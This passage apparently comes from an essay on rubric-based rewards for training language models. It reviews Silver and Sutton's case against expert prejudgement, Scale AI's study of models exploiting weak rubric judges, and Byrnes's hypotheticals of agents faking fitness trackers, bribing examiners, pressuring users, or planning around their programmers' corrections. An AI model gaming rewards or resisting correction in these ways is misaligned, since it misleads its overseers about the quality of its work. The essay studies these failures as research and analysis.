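In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post from OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe human-designed rubrics as explicit criteria for what a good answer should look like. They also started from reward models that had learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, and searched for written rubrics that would make a judge choose the same way. The rubric for ordinary users placed high value on concrete material such as code and lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The rubric for people who knew OpenAI's policies better put more emphasis on accuracy and following instructions.

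Those recovered rubrics describe tastes, including some bad ones, and give little advice on how to solve a problem. They also show that a reward without a written rubric can still contain people's values, though the values are harder to inspect. On this view, criteria that prescribe a method are drafting mistakes. An editor can delete them and leave an objective, which the narrow reading of the bitter lesson allows.

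Others think that rubrics put the expert's strategy into the reward, and some people who promote rubrics describe them this way. Scale AI calls its framework a way to "distill, scale, and apply" experts' knowledge. In its account of the legal work, it says companies can build a rubric if they have examples of successful chains of reasoning. It also says its method works by "directly steering the reasoning process", which is very close to what Sutton warned against.

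Some training methods use rubrics as instructions as well as rewards. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) puts the criteria into the prompt during training, then gradually withdraws them. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) calls criteria "a rich source of learning guidance" and uses them to find and train abilities that the model lacks. It reports scores on scientific questions up to 7.43 points higher than the starting model's. These methods suggest that rubrics contain useful advice, but they don't prove it, because a student who sees the marking scheme before an exam will usually do better even if the scheme lists only goals.

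In open-ended work, the goal can be hard to separate from the advice. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* gives an example in which a response introducing reinforcement learning earns 6 points for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward. This is a result criterion, since a beginner needs to know all three and the response can explain them in any order and with any examples. But choosing these three things is a large part of writing the introduction, and the expert has already done it for the model, much as somebody who labels a photograph has already recognised what is in it. A better introduction that began with something else and left out one of the three to cover later would lose points.

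A rubric that records what experts value should at least produce scores that agree with their overall judgements. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested this with practising lawyers, who graded legal work both by criteria and by choosing the better of two answers. The answers had three levels of quality, as *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports. The lawyers' choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely did. The lawyers apparently recognised quality that the criteria did not cover.

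That comparison put rubrics at a disadvantage, though. Answers at a higher level were better in every respect, which made it easy to choose the better answer overall, whereas real answers tend to be strong on one issue and weak on another. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers beforehand, either. In a separate study of US exams, a judge that used a rubric to compare pairs of answers did about as well as one that used it to score each answer separately.

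*Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* reports that doctors who devise checklists often disagree about the items and their weights, and that tradition and where they trained influence their opinions. Some of this disagreement may be about what matters to patients. But if two hospitals teach different ways of examining a knee and each writes its own way into its checklist, the checklists record habits that neither hospital need value for their own sake.

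Published rubrics provide considerable evidence that rubrics contain strategy. The bicarbonate rubric, which Gunjal and colleagues chose as an illustration, gives more than a third of its positive points to one calculation. But the explanation for the ten-year-old shows that a rubric can do without such criteria, and several groups of rubric writers are trying to leave them out. Anyone editing a rubric has to ask why the expert wanted each criterion, and the reason is often unclear from the wording.

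On the broad reading, removing the method criteria isn't enough, because people may still have to write new criteria for each new task. *JudgmentBench* used about $48,500 of lawyers' time on 30 tasks, or roughly $1,600 a task, including the pairwise comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues avoided most of that cost by having language models write some 40,000 rubrics, but the models worked from reference answers that an expert or a stronger model had to write first.

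## Whether an expert's rubric limits what a model can learn

Even if experts wrote rubrics for free and left out every criterion about method, their judgement could still hold a model back. Somebody has to decide whether an explanation meets a criterion such as "a ten-year-old could follow it", usually before any ten-year-old has read it. Sutton and David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo papers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) that rewards based on such judgements limit what a model can achieve. They expect future AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data.

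### The argument against prejudgement

Silver and Sutton say that language models usually train on "human prejudgement". An expert looks at what the model did and decides whether it was good, or picks the best of several attempts, without seeing what any of them would lead to. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. An expert who grades an action before it has had any consequences can only go by what they already believe works.
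2. Experts undervalue some strategies that work better than their favourites.
3. Training makes a model more likely to do whatever earns the higher reward.
4. Therefore a model trained on the expert's grades learns to avoid those better strategies, however much computation it uses.
5. A reward measured from consequences credits a strategy for working, whether or not any expert expected it to work.

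One of their examples is a cake recipe. Suppose a baker reads three recipes and rates them out of 10, and then some people eat the cakes and rate them too:

| Recipe | Baker's rating | Eaters' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Butter cake | 8 | 7 |
| Olive oil cake | 6 | 9 |
| Cake without sugar | 2 | 3 |

A model trained on the baker's ratings learns to recommend the butter cake. More training makes it recommend the butter cake more reliably, but never gets the eaters' rating above 7. If $s(a)$ is the score that the expert gives an action $a$ in advance, and $v(a)$ is how well the action turns out, then training that fully succeeds reaches

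$$v(a^*) \le \max_a v(a), \qquad \text{where } a^* = \arg\max_a s(a)$$

The two sides are equal only if the expert's favourite is also the best option.

Silver and Sutton instead want *grounded* rewards, which come from the effects of an action. A health assistant's reward could depend on its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting whether they enjoyed a cake or still have a headache.

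This distinction separates contributions that count as the same under the narrow reading of the bitter lesson. "People enjoy the cake" passes both practical tests for an objective because anyone can write it without knowing a recipe, and a surprising recipe could satisfy it. But the score can come from the baker's judgment or from reports by the people who eat the cake, and Silver and Sutton object only to the baker's judgment. Their objection is reasonable because a baker who hasn't tasted the cake has to predict its taste from the ingredients and instructions. The score then depends on the baker's beliefs about how to bake, even though the criterion mentions only the result, and two cakes that people enjoy equally can get different ratings.

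A reference answer is also a judgement made in advance, but 24 is the right answer, so storing it does not limit what a model can learn. Silver and Sutton quote the DeepSeek-R1 team with approval and praise AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and produced 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. They worry more about subjects in which the experts may be wrong. They suggest that a system trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through animism.

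### How high the ceiling is

The ceiling is the best response that the expert would recognise as the best, which may be well above anything the expert could write. As with chess and power grids, people can often recognise better work than they can produce, and the baker may be unable to bake the cake they rate highest. The argument for a ceiling therefore doesn't show that the model is limited to what the expert can do.

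The wording of a criterion also affects the limit. "Breaks 360 into its prime factors" rules out the explanation with rectangles, whereas "a ten-year-old could follow it" lets a judge who never thought of rectangles give that explanation full credit. Looser criteria allow more unexpected answers, but they also leave more for the judge to work out, which gives a model more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes.

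A rubric's maximum score also limits what a model can learn. Without the method criteria, the explanation with rectangles already scored 1.00, so an even clearer explanation would get the same score and training couldn't favor it. Grounded rewards can have this problem too. If every child who reads either explanation gets full marks on a test, the test needs harder questions to show which explanation is better.

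### When the measurement is wrong

The fifth step of the argument, about consequences, assumes that people measure the right ones. Byrnes (2025) disputes this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Silver and Sutton imagine a user asking an agent to improve their fitness, with the agent's reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes replies that the agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

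The inequality above applies here too, with the tracker's reading in place of the expert's score. But the two rewards tend to fail differently. The baker misses a good recipe because it looks odd, while a bad fitness plan gets a good tracker reading even though any coach would reject it on sight. An expert's judgment of a plan before it is tried can therefore be useful for limiting which methods a model may use, even if it's a poor measure of success.

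Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They suggest that users could report how satisfied they are, and a learned reward function could use those reports to adjust how it combines the measurements. People would then correct a bad reward by trial and error, though Silver and Sutton admit there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Byrnes answers that an agent can also game the reports, for example by pressuring the user. He adds that choosing cleverly among the available combinations of measurements doesn't help if every one of them rewards something dangerous.

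Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today and will for a while. He expects it to fail once agents can foresee that their programmers might change them and can plan around those changes. That part of his argument depends on agents much more capable than the systems that existed in 2025. The paint shaker example requires only a measurement that is easier to fake than to achieve honestly.

He also notes that some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind treat plans that humans don't understand as a danger to avoid, and study a training technique called MONA partly for that reason. They see a limit set by human understanding as an advantage. Byrnes finds MONA too restrictive. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals, but he thinks nobody knows how to make such goals safe.

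Consequences can also take a long time to measure. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs real trials, which take time. Suppose one treatment helps 80% of patients and another helps 82%. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial needs about 6,000 patients on each treatment to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A developer can't run such a trial for each of a model's 16 answers to a medical question, and it would be wrong to give patients doses just to see which ones work. For much of medicine, developers therefore have to rely on advance judgements of the answers, and can only try to make those judgements better.

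### Training against one judge and checking with three

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how training on rubrics goes wrong. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, whose developers generated them automatically from reference responses, so experts influenced them indirectly at most.

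The team trained the model twice in each field and changed only the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in each field. The panel had no part in the training.

Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

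$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts. Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits it at step $t$ but didn't at the previous check, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, $E_t$ is 40%.

| Share of new credit that the panel rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
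|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the model's new medical credit was for things the panel unanimously thought it hadn't done. In larger versions of the model, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

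Scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, confirm that this harmed the model. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while with the strong judge it finished at 0.316. Silver and Sutton's argument implies that progress will stop at some level, but with the weak judge, more training made the model worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted only some of them. For the bicarbonate rubric, this would mean crediting "identifies and applies the formula" to a response that only names the formula. In 34.6%, the judge filled in something the response had left unsaid, such as the reason for starting with a partial dose. In the other 29.4%, it accepted something on roughly the right topic. The weak judge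 made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

These mistakes are hard to study separately because a real judge has many biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge, which let them see when a model began to exploit each one and compare how easy the biases were to discover and to exploit.

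Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that developers can use if they can't afford a panel. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four runs, this difference in likelihood was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

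In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 out of 1 in medicine and 0.65 in science when it could see the criteria. Without them, the model never scored that high at any stage of training. The untrained model could evidently already meet most of the criteria, so the training mainly had to teach it what graders reward. That leaves little room for discovering strategies that experts undervalue.

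### What a perfect judge would miss

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues separated this problem from the judge's mistakes by comparing the original model with the version trained with the strong judge on medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it rated the responses without them.

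In the ratings without rubrics, which ran from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses also became 2.8 times as long. The rubrics mostly rewarded a response for containing something, and the model learned to include more. It met 42.5% of those criteria after training, up from 27.6%, but the share it met of the criteria about correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

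The comparison may exaggerate the decline. Judges rating without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate response to a long list with several mistakes. This is sensible for medicine, but it favours the original model's shorter responses. The team also ran each training set-up only once and had no doctors compare the two versions. Still, the panel rated the trained model lower for factual correctness as well as for length, and the lower rating for correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

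These rubrics gave too much credit to a bad strategy, while Silver and Sutton worry about an expert who gives too little credit to a good one. Removing the criteria about method wouldn't necessarily help, since a model can pad its response with relevant-sounding results as easily as with formulas.

Some researchers try to repair the rubric or make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that this leaves the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing them before training starts. Neither approach by itself adds evidence about consequences.

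### A detailed reward from about 100 expert judgements

Rubrics can also help a model learn things that it would never learn from a simple measure of success. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite people's questions as search queries. A *sparse* reward for this task gives 1 if the top three documents include the answer and 0 otherwise, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight failed rewrites. A *dense* reward gives partial credit, so it can still rank the failures.

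The team, at the investment company Vanguard, asked experts to grade about 100 rewrites by whether the documents they found answered the question, and to explain each grade. The explanations became a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the important names and dates. After checking the rubric against expert grades, the team had a judge model apply it throughout training. The full reward was

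$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}$$

where $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ measures how prominently the answer appears in the search results, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the rubric score, and $a$ sets the balance between them.

Only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in reward for the model to learn from with the sparse reward, compared with 44% with the combined reward. The trained model scored up to 6% higher for finding the answer in the top three documents, and up to 6.7% higher on a measure that also depends on how near the top the answer appears. These gains are fairly small next to the nearly sevenfold increase in usable groups, so the model probably learned little from many of the extra comparisons.

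The comparison doesn't show how much the experts contributed, because $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ also gives partial credit. Bansal and colleagues say their method needs no correct answer for each question, but $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ uses stored answers to recognise which documents contain the answer. Their motivation was financial services, but they tested the method on general questions, using 79,000 for training.

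Silver and Sutton would probably approve of how the experts graded, because the experts could see which documents each rewrite found and so were judging results. But the rubric turns those judgements into rules about the rewrite itself. $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ also has such a rule. It multiplies the search score by a number between 0.4 and 1, depending on how many of the question's words and names the rewrite keeps.

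Suppose a well-formed rewrite shares no words with the question but finds the answer in all three top documents. It scores 1 × 0.4 = 0.40. A rewrite that keeps the question's words but finds the answer only in the second and third documents scores 0.53, so this part of the reward favours the worse search. The rule is meant to stop a model from guessing an answer and searching for documents that mention its guess. But it also penalises rewrites that contain no guess and work because they use different words.

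On the broad reading, this is an attractive use of experts, because they make 100 judgements once and a developer can use those judgements for 79,000 questions. The experts' work stays this small only while the same four criteria suit new kinds of question.

### Rubrics that change during training

Mahmoud and colleagues cite research arguing that rubrics written before training miss habits that a model picks up later. In one case they mention, models learned to fool the judge by adding long self-evaluations, and the researchers proposed new criteria to stop this. Other methods compare pairs of responses during training and use the differences to write new criteria. DR Tulu, a 2025 project on training models to do in-depth research, also uses evolving rubrics.

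A rubric can limit a model less if the expert revises it after seeing the model's responses, because an expert who writes it in advance has to imagine every good response. After seeing the rectangles explanation, the expert can realise that it works, delete the criterion about prime factors, and let the model get credit for rectangles from then on. The expert is still judging the explanation before any child has read it, but with more information than when the rubric was first written.

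A language model can revise a rubric thousands of times without an expert. People still choose the prompts, tell the model which kinds of differences matter, and decide whether the new criteria have improved anything. A model biased toward long answers could easily add criteria that reward length, and the bias would grow with each revision.

### Rubrics from a model's own answers

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also removes the expert's reference answer. The model in training writes several answers to a question. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one answer, which may take a fact from one and a warning from another. The frozen copy then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria based on the combined answer, and a separate judge model checks each original answer against them. Each answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

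For a question about mild high blood pressure, the criteria might include suggesting changes to diet and exercise, recommending a visit to a doctor, and avoiding a definite diagnosis. Jayalath and colleagues argue that a judge can check narrow criteria like these more consistently than it can rate a whole answer.

Jayalath and colleagues tested three small models on HealthBench and on 500 competition mathematics problems. In mathematics, the combined answer differed from the most common one on 5–15% of questions, and it could be right even when every original answer was wrong. They report that the trained models match or exceed the quality of combined answers while using a ninth of the computation at the time of use.

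They say the process uses no human annotation, which is true of the reward but leaves out several human contributions. People supplied the health conversations, wrote the instructions for combining answers and drafting criteria, and chose the judge. Physicians wrote the rubrics used to measure whether the method worked. The original model had also learned most of its medical knowledge from human text.

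On the broad reading this is progress, because another thousand rubrics need computation but very little human work. It doesn't remove the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe, though, because they object to verdicts made without seeing consequences, and that objection applies whether a person or a model makes them. If every answer repeats the same outdated advice about blood pressure, the combined answer will probably repeat it too, and the criteria will reward it. An expert might have read about a recent trial, but the frozen copy has only the information it started with.

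The method also depends on differences between a model's answers. Jayalath and colleagues found that models stopped improving once their answers became similar, because little was left to combine. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, the rules of Go determined the winner, so the results of games could show that a move was bad even if the network had always favoured it.

### An experiment on method criteria

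None of these results settles whether criteria that prescribe a method limit a model as computation grows. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge, Bansal and colleagues made the reward more detailed, and Jayalath and colleagues had a model write the criteria. A direct test would keep the judge, the level of detail and the source of the criteria fixed, and change only whether the rubric prescribes a method.

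Programming would be a good place to start, because hidden tests can measure success without using either rubric. Suppose experts write rubrics for 2,000 programming tasks. For a task that involves sorting a million records, "finishes within a second" is a result criterion and "uses quicksort" is a method criterion. Several other experts would label the criteria independently. The researchers would then train copies of the same model on three versions of the rubrics:

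| Version | What the researchers remove |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | nothing |
| Results only | every method criterion |
| Shortened rubric | other criteria with the same total weight, chosen at random |

The shortened rubric is needed because removing criteria may do harm regardless of their content, as Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest. Each version would need training runs with 1, 4, 16 and 64 times a baseline amount of computation. Before training, the researchers should also identify some tasks where an unusual program is known to beat the experts' usual approach, because a criterion that requires the experts' method can't hold the model back if that method is already the best one.

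The full rubric would probably lead at first, because its method criteria give a weak model partial credit. If those criteria limit learning, the results-only version should overtake it on the hidden tests as computation grows, mostly on tasks where an unusual solution works better. If the full rubric still leads on those tasks with 64 times the computation, the method criteria help more than they hurt, at least at that scale. If hidden test scores fall for every version while rubric scores rise, the model is exploiting the judge, and the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a stronger judge before drawing conclusions about method criteria.
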